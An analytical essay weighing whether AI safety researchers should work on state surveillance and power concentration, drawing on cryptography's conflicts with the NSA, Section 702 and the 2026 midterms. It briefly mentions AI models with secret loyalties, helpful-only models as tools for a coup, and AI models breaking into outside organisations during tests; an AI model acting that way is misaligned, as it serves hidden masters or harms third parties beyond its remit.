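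This example is particularly important for AI safety because the harm doesn't require any individual AI system to misbehave. Making each auditor more honest or careful wouldn't solve the problem. Barak calls such risks "no less catastrophic than bioweapons" and wants AI companies to track and report them in the same way. He gives no estimate to support the comparison, and he made it while explaining why he saw an opportunity in his employer's new deal with the Pentagon.

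Some of Barak's readers doubted that companies could track surveillance as they track bioweapons. A request to match names with addresses looks like normal data analysis, and the abuse may be visible only across thousands of requests, which OpenAI might be unable to inspect in a classified system. One reader thought even a 50% chance of stopping a department that acted in bad faith was a big stretch. Barak agreed that surveillance would need different methods, but thought the general process of testing models and adding safeguards would still work. Neither cited an existing test that could settle the matter. Developing one is a fairly technical task that AI safety researchers are well placed to do.

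### Whom safety work serves

A harsher criticism is that safety work can strengthen would-be dictators if it ignores power. In the comments on *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a LessWrong user complained that alignment researchers were only "aligning AI to its owners". The user argued that AI companies decide how much risk they can tolerate, so when researchers invent a better safety technique, the companies speed up until the risk to themselves is as high as before, while everyone else faces more risk, including the loss of jobs. The user gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to produce answers that people rate highly, and thought it had accelerated the race between companies. The user also thought that obedient AI gives more power to those who already have it, and that power corrupts people. The user concluded that researchers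 who align AI to its owners should quit.

Another user answered with Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants. On this view, who the operator should be is a separate problem, and the technical problem is worth solving regardless. A third participant thought that some division of labour was necessary and that alignment researchers weren't mainly responsible for how society distributes power, but also called building powerful AI "a political act" and wanted more people inside the companies to think of themselves as political actors.

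Christiano's definition is a sensible way to divide up research, but it doesn't address the complaint, which is about consequences. The plotters in Forethought's scenarios need AI that reliably follows orders. If alignment researchers produce it and nobody restricts who may give the orders, they will have solved one of the plotters' problems. Abandoning alignment research would be a poor remedy, though, because the tests for secret loyalties also depend on it, and companies that built powerful systems without it could easily end up with AI that obeys nobody.

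The criticism is more useful as a warning about details that researchers miss when they don't think about power. An AI company may train a "helpful-only" version of a model, one that follows instructions without refusing harmful requests, for internal use and testing. This would be an ideal tool for someone inside the company who was planning a coup. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* asked why companies needed to create such a model. A co-author thought companies could plausibly manage without one, by making special versions for particular tests and deleting them afterwards. A researcher who worries only about accidents has much less reason to suggest this.

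### Forecasts that caution never tests

Avoidance may also rest on a wrong prediction. According to Alfour, who devised ControlAI's campaign in Britain, policy experts warned before it began that politicians would not be open to discussing binding regulation, superintelligence or human extinction. They thought these subjects were too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in public life can discuss without seeming extreme. Alfour believes the experts treated legislators as if they had considered the arguments and needed persuading, when most had never heard them. ControlAI won the support of 112 British lawmakers by sending cold emails and then explaining the risks to those who would listen.

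ControlAI produced that count itself, and legislators who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open-minded than the rest. More importantly, the campaign was about extinction, which no British ministry wants, whereas several public bodies benefit from surveillance. The experts seem to have been wrong about whether politicians would listen, but their mistake is much weaker evidence of how an intelligence agency would respond to a campaign against one of its programmes.

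It does illustrate how people who follow cautious forecasts rarely find out if the forecasts are wrong. If ControlAI had taken the advice and stuck to current issues, British politicians would have kept hearing little about extinction, and the experts could have taken the silence as confirmation.

Kempner found a similar pattern among the NIH's researchers. Some 55% of them thought the agency had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34% thought their own chances had fallen. Kempner attributes the difference to their self-censorship, which they believed would protect them. But self-censorship also removed much of the evidence that could have shown whether it was necessary. When an edited application succeeded, its author couldn't know whether the original would have succeeded too. The edits also made it hard for anyone to use the grant database to check whether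 funding for the subject had really dropped.

But some predictions are too dangerous to test. ControlAI risked little by emailing a member of parliament, and it could have stopped after a few angry replies. A group that provokes a security agency can't undo it so easily, and firearm researchers waited 24 years for Congress to restore dedicated funding. So Alfour's experience gives good reason to test warnings about embarrassment, but much less reason to ignore warnings about retaliation.

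### Taking a side by keeping quiet

In *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, Rogaway (2015) told his fellow cryptographers that avoiding politics did not make them neutral. He was responding to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, which most of his colleagues seemed to think had little to do with them. Rogaway distinguished overt politics, such as signing a manifesto, from the implicit politics of technical work that changes who has power. A physicist who helps build a nuclear bomb has affected politics enormously even if he never votes. Cryptography determines who can read whose messages, so its researchers affect politics too.

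His best evidence concerns two papers from the early 1980s. One, by David Chaum, showed how people could send email without revealing who was writing to whom. The other, by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, gave a rigorous definition of secure encryption. Each had around 4,000 citations by 2015, but the ten most-cited papers that built on Chaum's shared no conferences or journals with the ten that built on Goldwasser and Micali's. Cryptographers had made Goldwasser and Micali's paper a foundation of their field and left Chaum's mostly to outsiders.

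Rogaway thinks cryptographers neglected Chaum's problem because the social and political language of the work that followed it put them off. He rejects the explanation that the problem was harder to treat mathematically, because they quickly accepted one that was even harder to formalise, in which several parties compute something together without revealing their data. Twenty papers are a small sample, and he concedes that the language isn't the only explanation. But if he is even partly right, a field that prided itself on neutrality neglected its most basic privacy problem partly because of the social and political language around it.

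Rogaway also argues that apparently neutral research can help those who already hold power. In identity-based encryption, a person's email address serves as their public key, which is convenient, but a central authority must issue everyone's secret keys and can therefore read everyone's messages. Papers call this authority a "private key generator", which makes it sound like a piece of software. He makes a similar criticism of differential privacy, which adds random noise to a database's answers so that they reveal very little about any one person. The standard version treats the people who query the database as the threat and trusts its owner, who Rogaway says is often the main danger in practice.

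This is a problem for Barez and colleagues, who recommend differential privacy as a defence against authoritarian governments. An expert told Rogaway about versions in which everyone keeps their own data, which would fit the purpose much better. Rogaway expected organisations to nearly always choose a central database anyway, because it is more efficient and authorities like to hold data. Who holds the original records therefore determines whether the method restrains a government or gives it a respectable excuse to collect more. Researchers who consider the question of who holds the data off limits are likely to overlook this difference.

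It is less clear that a field loses the public's trust by staying silent. Rogaway makes a moral argument and doesn't measure trust. Advocacy raised scientists' credibility in some experiments when the proposals were uncontroversial, but restrictions on security agencies are controversial. Still, a field can lose the trust of its own members by staying silent. The LessWrong user who attacked alignment research had once collaborated with Christiano, and now thought that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whom the community used to disdain, had been right all along. One disillusioned insider proves little about a whole field, but AI safety is small and can't easily replace experienced people.

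A defender of silence could reply that cryptographers benefited from it, because they kept their freedom to publish while other people took up the political problems. The cypherpunks, activists who wanted to protect individual liberty with code, championed tools for private communication, and a separate research community grew up around privacy. Cryptography's survival alongside the NSA is therefore weaker evidence that confrontation is safe, because much of the academic field had stopped confronting anyone. But research on secure messaging suffered from this division of labour. There was a great deal of it by 2015, and Rogaway found it unclear what most of it achieved, partly because so little of it drew on the theory that cryptographers had developed.

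The last argument for avoiding contested work is that it could get the field shut down, which would end all of its research. This would be decisive if closure were likely. Suppose that work on surveillance and the concentration of power makes up a tenth of the useful work AI safety could do, and that nobody else would do it. Avoiding it loses that tenth for certain. A 2% chance of losing everything is a smaller expected loss, while a 20% chance is a larger one. Nobody has a good estimate of the real chance, but gun research survived even a successful attack, so total closure is probably an unusually bad outcome.

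## Whether the technology and the hostility are already locked in

People on both sides sometimes skip this weighing because they think the outcome is settled. The commenter on markov's post called surveillance technology "already locked in". If that is true, AI safety would take a political risk by opposing it and achieve little. Others think the hostility towards AI safety is locked in, because governments and companies that want fast progress will oppose the field whatever it does. If they are right, opposing surveillance adds little political exposure, and the field may as well do it.

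The commenter came close to holding both views, having also predicted that the field would get into trouble even if it ignored surveillance. The two views are compatible, but together they don't help the field decide whether to work on surveillance, because the work would be useless but would also add almost no political trouble.

Each argument also leaves out a step. People may be able to limit a technology they can't abolish, and an opponent who is certain to attack may still attack harder.

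### Cryptographers against the NSA

Cryptography is a good test of the claim about technology, because the NSA, the agency the commenter feared, spent decades trying to control it. Governments did most of the serious research on codes until 1976. That year Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical way to do this.

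In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this work. He warned that publishing it might break arms export law, which covered encryption. The MIT team stopped sending out their paper for several months, though thousands of people had asked for it. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' work himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government prosecuted nobody. The NSA said that Meyer had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later agreed.

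Other pressure was clearly official. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, wanted to patent. It withdrew the order within months after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research instead. Adleman objected because he feared the NSA would then have a say in what he published.

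In 1981 a committee of academics and officials proposed a compromise. Researchers could choose to send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes but could not block publication. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented. The scheme gave the NSA early warning of new results and some influence over willing authors.

The government's next major attempt concerned products. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an NSA design for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of a key to every chip, and police with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. For this to work, each chip sent a block of data identifying its key, and the receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values,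 so a user could try random blocks until one passed and then hold an encrypted conversation that the police couldn't unlock. Hardly anyone outside the government wanted the chip, and the plan ended within a few years. In 2000 the government dropped most of its export limits on encryption.

Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA was still working against encryption, through a programme that cost roughly $250 million a year and included covertly weakening commercial encryption products. But the disclosures pushed companies to encrypt more. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, for about a billion users.

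Encryption has limited what some companies can hand over. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes a grand jury subpoena that the messaging service Signal received in October 2026. Signal could provide only the date someone created the account and the date it last connected. Many other services still hold contact details, connection records and backups that they can unlock, and encryption doesn't protect messages from an agency that breaks into the phone itself. Cryptographers and the companies that adopted their work therefore removed one very valuable kind of access, the ability to read messages at the provider, but left much of the rest.

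Cryptographers came through these conflicts well. They started an annual conference in 1981, during the dispute over publication, and the inventors of public-key cryptography and RSA later won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. But some people suffered, including Phil Zimmermann, who released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and spent about three years under criminal investigation before prosecutors dropped the case. The export rules also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys that the rules had once required American companies to use abroad.

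The commenter had predicted that a working privacy technology would provoke an "allergic reaction" from states. States did react, but mostly against products, standards and a few individuals. They made no general attack on mathematics or computer science departments.

This is only limited reassurance for AI safety. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, so cryptographers had rich allies. Few businesses have as much to gain from limits on police cameras. A cryptographer can also do important work with pencil and paper, and nobody can take it back once it is published, whereas an AI safety researcher may need continued access to a company's model, which the company can end. The case shows that a determined agency can fail to hold back a technology, but it is weaker evidence about how a small field without commercial allies would fare.

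### Surveillance laws that changed

Laws are easier to reverse than published mathematics, and campaigners have ended at least one large American surveillance programme. Snowden's first disclosure was that the NSA was collecting phone records in bulk from American companies, including who called whom, when, and for how long. In January 2014 an official oversight board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the programme made a concrete difference. An appeals court ruled the collection illegal in May 2015, and Congress ended it the next month with the USA Freedom Act.

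Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA had to request those connected to particular targets. The agency still received more than 500 million records in 2017, so the change was smaller than it sounds. The companies also sometimes sent records the NSA had no right to receive. The NSA shut down this replacement program in early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

So a government can give up a programme it has thoroughly adopted. But this one was expensive and had produced very little, so its defenders had a weak case. A better test is a programme that officials value highly.

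Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is such a programme. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without individual warrants. WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The agencies also collect messages from Americans in contact with the targets, and the FBI can search these without a warrant. Critics want a judge to approve such searches.

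Congress let the surveillance law lapse on 12 June 2026. According to AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), 19 Republicans joined nearly all Democrats to defeat a temporary extension, 218 to 198. Privacy was one reason, but Democrats also objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, who had used a housing post to pursue mortgage fraud investigations of the president's perceived enemies. If Trump had picked someone else, the extension might well have passed.

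The lapse has had little practical effect so far. In March a court approved a year of collection, so the agencies can continue until 17 March 2027. WBAA reports that companies refusing to comply risk fines of $250,000 a day. Intelligence director Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of foreign communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* In 2025 the agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets, about four times as many as in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures. The commenter's claim looks quite strong when judged by the amount of collection.

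The case for lock-in looks weaker for searches of Americans' messages. The FBI counted 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a 94% drop, and in 2024 Congress wrote the bureau's approval procedures into law. The true drop may be smaller. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a secret court ruling that criticised agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging this as a search. The article is a critic's commentary, and outsiders can't tell how many searches the count missed while the ruling stays secret.

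Some of the best evidence that the law can change comes from a politician who supports the Section 702 programme. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to renew it before the Democrats took control of Congress in January, because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Ron Wyden, a senator who has fought for a warrant rule for years, told Sledge (2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. As of 18 November, negotiators had not settled whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill.

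The campaigners are still active too. More than 25 civil liberties groups signed a letter in November opposing a hurried renewal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped lead the effort, was founded in 1990 and has quarrelled with security agencies for most of its existence. Such groups choose their funders and hire their lawyers with these conflicts in mind, so their survival doesn't show that a university laboratory on a federal grant would be equally safe.

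Across these cases, campaigners found it very hard to stop foreign intelligence collection. They had more success limiting how agencies used the data and making some data unavailable. This matters for AI because much of the new danger would come from analyzing the data. A government that has already bought ten years of location records will probably keep them, but it may not yet have AI systems that read every record and pick out its opponents. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay prompted partly by Anthropic's refusal to help with domestic mass surveillance, predicts that cheap AI will greatly change what people can expect to keep private. The essay still calls for looking for "a good spot to land", which makes sense only if several outcomes are still possible. Rules on how agencies may use such AI systems are easier to win before the agencies depend on the systems.

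### When the hostility began

If work on surveillance caused the hostility towards AI safety, the hostility should have appeared after that work, and opponents should have complained about the work. Most of the record since 2023 doesn't fit this pattern.

In October 2023 Politico reported on a network, funded largely by Open Philanthropy, that paid the salaries of AI policy fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics in the article feared that the fellows would draw attention to distant catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, and that the policies they favoured would help the largest AI companies. The complaint was about money and influence, and nobody accused the network of threatening an intelligence agency. An AI safety group that had spent more time on present-day surveillance might have answered part of the complaint.

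Officials then began to voice suspicion. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the attorney general to look into whether foreign organisations were illegally influencing American AI policy, and named the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. He objected to European-style regulation. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." David Sacks's accusations against safety advocates that October were also about regulation. He said Anthropic was using fear to win rules that would suit it.

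OpenAI's legal demands had a similar background. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode. OpenAI was seeking his private messages about SB 53, a Californian bill on AI safety. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Encode had filed a brief in the case, but this did not adequately explain why it wanted messages about a state bill. Calvin believed OpenAI was trying to intimidate its critics. The other groups had mostly objected to OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional company, and none of these disputes concerned surveillance.

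Industry money came next, with the launch in August 2025 of Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). Its donors included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. One of its main targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress.

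In the Bores race, a committee linked to Leading the Future ran advertisements attacking Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use to find people to deport. Bores said he had left over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, had co-founded Palantir. The people behind the advertisements evidently thought that helping the state watch people would lose a candidate votes in a Democratic primary. A record of opposing surveillance might therefore have protected him with those voters, contrary to what people who fear retaliation would expect.

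The closest thing to a large official inquiry in 2026 concerned a related cause. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that two Republican committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the tax authorities in September to investigate groups that oppose data centres and that the chairmen linked to Chinese interests. RedState is a partisan website and clearly approves of the request. The article names left-wing groups and media outlets, not AI safety organisations, and the dispute is over construction, but AI safety charities depend on the same tax exemption.

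Opponents of AI safety have mostly objected to regulation, to the field's money or to its influence on officials. The one major exception is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which mass surveillance was one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. The field would therefore have faced most of this hostility even if it had avoided work on surveillance.

However, the record doesn't show that every powerful actor is already hostile. The opponents so far have mainly been AI companies, their investors, critics of billionaire funding and politicians who want fewer rules. None of these episodes involved an intelligence agency that felt its own programmes were under threat. Such an agency would be a new opponent, and it is hard to predict what it would do from past attacks by investors.

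Work on surveillance could also lose the field some political allies. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, both wanted Section 702 renewed before the new Congress. An AI safety group that joined the campaign against renewal would be opposing two influential members of the party whose legislators have been pressing hardest for action on AI. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 19 House Democrats asked for hearings in August, after AI models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Himes and Warner might not hold the disagreement against the group, but the group would be worse off if they did.

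### The 2026 election

The 2026 midterm campaign suggests that opposition to AI safety rises and falls quickly. If it were locked in, it should have been fairly steady.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares Leading the Future with Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and gets money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 congressional candidates had won when the article appeared, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million and won ten of seventeen. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and would have won without it, so the difference in win rates exaggerates its strength. Those elected with Public First's help include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's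 AI law.

Results in close races were worse for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Because the count combines the two industries and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that night, voters' views on AI may explain only part of the losses.

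Some of Leading the Future's supporters had already pulled back. The group spent $8 million to help defeat Bores in June, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman then abandoned a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would give no more. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI committees changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Byron Donalds, a Republican whom Leading the Future had spent over $2 million to help elect governor of Florida, ended up supporting state AI rules that its funders opposed.

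Attitudes in government have also swung before. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, points out that the summit where Vance dismissed AI safety was part of the same series as Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The two summits were only about fifteen months apart.

The field's own conduct may affect how strong the opposition becomes. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that sending a large amount of safety money through a few similar organisations gives opponents an obvious target to raise money against. He thinks they can often derail such spending with a fraction of the sum. The Bores race fits this, although Bores's rival had been the favourite from the start. Leicht also reports that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid taking any position on AI because the issue now attracts so much money. If he is right, the field can make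 opposition worse by spending clumsily on subjects unrelated to surveillance, so the opposition isn't locked in.

### How far the parties have divided

Polarisation would be the hardest form of hostility to reverse, since a party's supporters can go on rejecting a cause long after the original quarrel. Voters had not become very polarised over AI by 2025. That year, the Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more worried party in Pew's earlier surveys. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

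Pew found a bigger difference on trust. About 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Trump was president, so many people were probably judging his administration as much as the idea of regulation.

In NBC's exit poll for the 2026 election, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. That figure isn't broken down by party, but two-thirds is too many to come from one party alone. Suppose 55% of voters chose Democrats and all of them expected harm. The other 12 points would have to come from the remaining 45% of voters, so more than a quarter of that group would have to agree. The real share was presumably higher, because some Democrats must be optimistic about AI. This rules out a complete split by party, though the gap between parties could still be large.

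Politicians are dividing faster than voters. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats across the country campaigning against the AI industry and its donors, who gave mainly to Republicans. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called for the new majority to make protecting people from "AI billionaires" a top priority. If voters come to see regulating AI as something Democrats do to Republican donors, Republican voters may start to oppose it, even those who now worry about the technology.

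Some evidence suggests that the hostility is not yet locked in. Public First also backed Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. One advocate who met Republican congressional staff in 2025 found that they weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to hear the Trump administration's position. Together, the exit poll, the Pew and Gallup surveys and the behaviour of politicians suggest that polarisation has begun among political leaders, but that many Republican voters could still come to support or oppose AI safety.

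Surveillance divides the parties less neatly than AI regulation does. The coalition that defeated the Section 702 extension included liberal Democrats and Republicans who still resent the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign. Positions also depend on who is president. Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) notes that Trump opposed Section 702 under Joe Biden and now considers it crucial. A group that asked for the same warrant rule under both presidents would annoy both administrations, but it could point to its consistency if anyone called it partisan.

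### Certain hostility can still get worse

People who are certain to oppose AI safety can still vary in how strongly they oppose it. A donor who is certain to fund attacks on the field can give $1 million or $20 million, and an official who already dislikes a charity can ignore its letters or try to end its tax exemption. Work on surveillance could therefore still add political risk. The argument from locked-in hostility usually concludes that it adds none, because powerful people already oppose AI safety and will go on opposing it whatever the field does. The first premise is largely true of some companies and investors, and the second may be true of the most committed, but the conclusion doesn't follow even if both are true.

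The conclusion would follow if opponents were already doing everything they could, but they clearly aren't. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the campaign and spent at least $54 million. Donors never delivered some of the difference, but a network determined to win at any cost would probably have spent more in November's close races.

The inquiry into data-centre opponents shows how a conflict can escalate. Members of Congress first asked several groups for documents. The groups refused, subpoenas followed in July, and by September the chairmen wanted a tax investigation and were talking about prosecutions. Someone who had said at the start that hostility was certain would have been right, but could not have known from that how far it would go.

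The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, still had a good deal to lose after it had attracted OpenAI's hostility. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said that insurers refused to cover it after OpenAI's subpoenas. OpenAI may not have intended this, but a group that can't get insurance may have to stop publishing criticism or risk its founder's savings.

Work on surveillance could make things worse in a similar way, by giving an existing opponent a stronger motive or bringing in a new one with different powers. Unlike investors, who can fund advertisements, governments can classify a researcher's work, withhold a security clearance or refuse a visa. They have rarely used these powers against research groups in the disputes over AI safety since 2023.

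## Putting exposure into the choice of risks

Whether a field should take on a project that might provoke a government depends on how much the project would achieve, how much it would raise the chance or severity of a backlash, and how much other work the field could lose. People in these disputes mostly argue about the chance of retaliation and leave the rest vague. Putting numbers on all of these factors helps, even if the numbers are made up.

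### A simple model

The following formula is only an illustration and doesn't come from the literature:

net value = D − (p₁ × L₁ − p₀ × L₀) × V

D is the direct value of the contested work, and V is the value of everything else the field does. The chance of a damaging backlash is p, and L is the share of V that the field would then lose. The subscript 1 means somebody does the contested work, and 0 means nobody does. So p₀ × L₀ × V is the field's expected loss from baseline hostility, and the whole amount subtracted from D is the added exposure.

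Suppose that the field's other work is worth 100 units, that a project on state surveillance is worth 2, and that a backlash would destroy 30% of the other work. If the project raises the chance of a backlash from 10% to 15%, the field loses 0.05 × 0.3 × 100 = 1.5 units on average, so the project is slightly better than not doing it. If it raises the chance to 20%, the average loss is 3 units and the field is better off without the project. The project's value equals the average loss when the chance rises by 2 ÷ (0.3 × 100), or about 6.7 percentage points.

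The table adds cases in which the hostility is locked in, and one in which the technology is locked in too.

| Situation | D | Chance of backlash, without and with the work | Share of other work lost, without and with | Added exposure | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rise in the chance | 2 | 10%, 15% | 30%, 30% | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| Large rise in the chance | 2 | 10%, 20% | 30%, 30% | 3 | −1 |
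| Hostility locked in | 2 | 60%, 62% | 30%, 30% | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| Hostility locked in, but the work makes it harsher | 2 | 60%, 62% | 30%, 35% | 3.7 | −1.7 |
| Hostility and technology both locked in | 0.4 | 60%, 62% | 30%, 30% | 0.6 | −0.2 |

When a backlash is already likely, a project can't make it much more likely, so it adds little exposure. But if the project also makes the backlash harsher, the loss rises from 0.6 to 3.7 units. Extra harshness adds more to the loss when a backlash is more likely. If a field had few enemies and the project raised its chance of a backlash from 5% to 7%, the same increase in harshness would bring the loss to only 0.95 units, and the field should go ahead. People who say that the field's enemies will attack it anyway can therefore worry less about provoking an attack, but they should worry more about making it worse.

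If the technology is locked in, even a loss of 0.6 is too high. But D depends on the project. A project on rules for AI analysis might still have a D of 2 when a project to end foreign intelligence collection has a D of 0.4.

The example sets the project's value high. If 1,000 people work in the field and V is 100, a project worth 2 does as much good as twenty average people. A three-person project of average quality would be worth 0.3 and could justify a rise of only one percentage point, though a small project is less likely to annoy anybody.

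The 30% loss, on the other hand, is pessimistic. As far as the public record shows, no backlash has yet set AI safety back by nearly that much. If the loss were 5%, the project worth 2 could raise the chance of a backlash by up to 40 percentage points before it did more harm than good.

V, the value of the field's other work, matters just as much, but people rarely argue about it. Someone who puts it at 50 units instead of 100 should tolerate twice as large a rise in the chance of a backlash. So the people who value AI safety most have the most reason to avoid provoking one. They may be right, but people in the field are not neutral judges of how important it is.

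### Allies, duties and bad estimates

The formula includes the harm from a backlash but omits the benefit of gaining supporters. Suppose a surveillance project attracts supporters who make the rest of the field's work 2% more valuable, which adds 2 units. The project that raises the chance of a backlash by ten points then goes from −1 to +1. Anthropic's refusal won it a wide range of supporters, but a small research group can't count on as much support.

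Some people also believe they have duties that hold whatever the consequences. An engineer may believe that she must never help a government hunt down dissidents, even if her refusal ruins her employer's other projects. Adding a few units to D doesn't capture this belief, because if her refusal were worth 5 units, a threat to destroy 6 units of other work ought to change her mind. Such a duty is meant to hold however much other work is threatened.

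This kind of duty settles fewer cases than one might expect, because most research on surveillance doesn't involve refusing to take part in anything. A researcher who works on interpretability and leaves police databases to others hasn't helped to persecute anyone. Duties can also count against contested work. A group that provokes an agency puts other groups' grants at risk without asking them, and someone could reasonably think that wrong even if the expected gain is positive.

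The biggest practical problem is estimating p, which nobody can do well because nobody has counted the fields that provoked powerful actors and escaped a backlash. Relying on a best guess, as people usually do, can mislead. Suppose a group thinks there is a 90% chance that an agency will more or less ignore its project, adding 2 percentage points to the chance of a backlash, and a 10% chance that the agency will treat it as an attack, adding 50. The average increase is 6.8 points, which is just above the break-even point, although the most likely increase is far below it.

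If the group thought an angry reaction 5% likely instead of 10%, the average would fall to 4.4 points and the answer would change. Probably no one outside the agency can tell 5% from 10% here, so the arithmetic can't be used to decide when the benefit and the harm are this close. It is more useful when one clearly outweighs the other, as with a minor project that would enrage a ministry or an important one that would irritate a single official.

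### When one group can expose the rest

The formula adds up gains and losses for the whole field, but each group decides for itself. Any group can start a campaign against a security agency, and if the agency retaliates broadly, the other groups share the damage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that well-meaning groups in this position will start harmful projects too often, a problem they called the unilateralist's curse.

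It resembles an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Suppose that each group estimates a project's value with random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The true value is −1, as it was for the project that raised the chance of a backlash by ten points, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any one group has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The most optimistic group decides whether the project happens, even though the average estimate may be accurate. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%, and with ten it is over 80%.

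One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for sport. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should become less willing to act alone. Groups can compare their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each group can ask what the project would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, because its decision matters only in that case. In one worked example, projects are as likely to be bad as good, and errors in the estimates are as large as the real differences between projects. There, a lone group should act on any estimate above zero, but each of two groups should require at least 0.54, and each of four should require at least 1. By that standard, the surveillance project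 with an estimated net value of 0.5 becomes doubtful once a second group could start it.

Groups that still disagree can keep their opinions but follow a majority vote, or what they think the result of one would be. American microbiologists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February produced guidelines for resuming the work.

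The curse also works in reverse when any one participant can block a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. If AI safety adopted a norm that let any worried group stop the others, the most frightened group would decide for everyone, and the field would give up too much. The argument therefore supports deciding together, with more restraint where a single group can expose the others and more boldness where a single group can hold them back.

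History is a problem for this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues raise this example themselves and concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post written in reply, bases its argument on that concession.

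They answer first that people may remember unilateral acts that turned out well more readily than those that turned out badly. Second, even if such acts have done good overall, this may be because past societies suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse happened to push in the right direction. The second answer is sound, but it makes their advice depend on how reluctant a community already is to act alone. They accept that where people are too reluctant, more conformity would make things worse.

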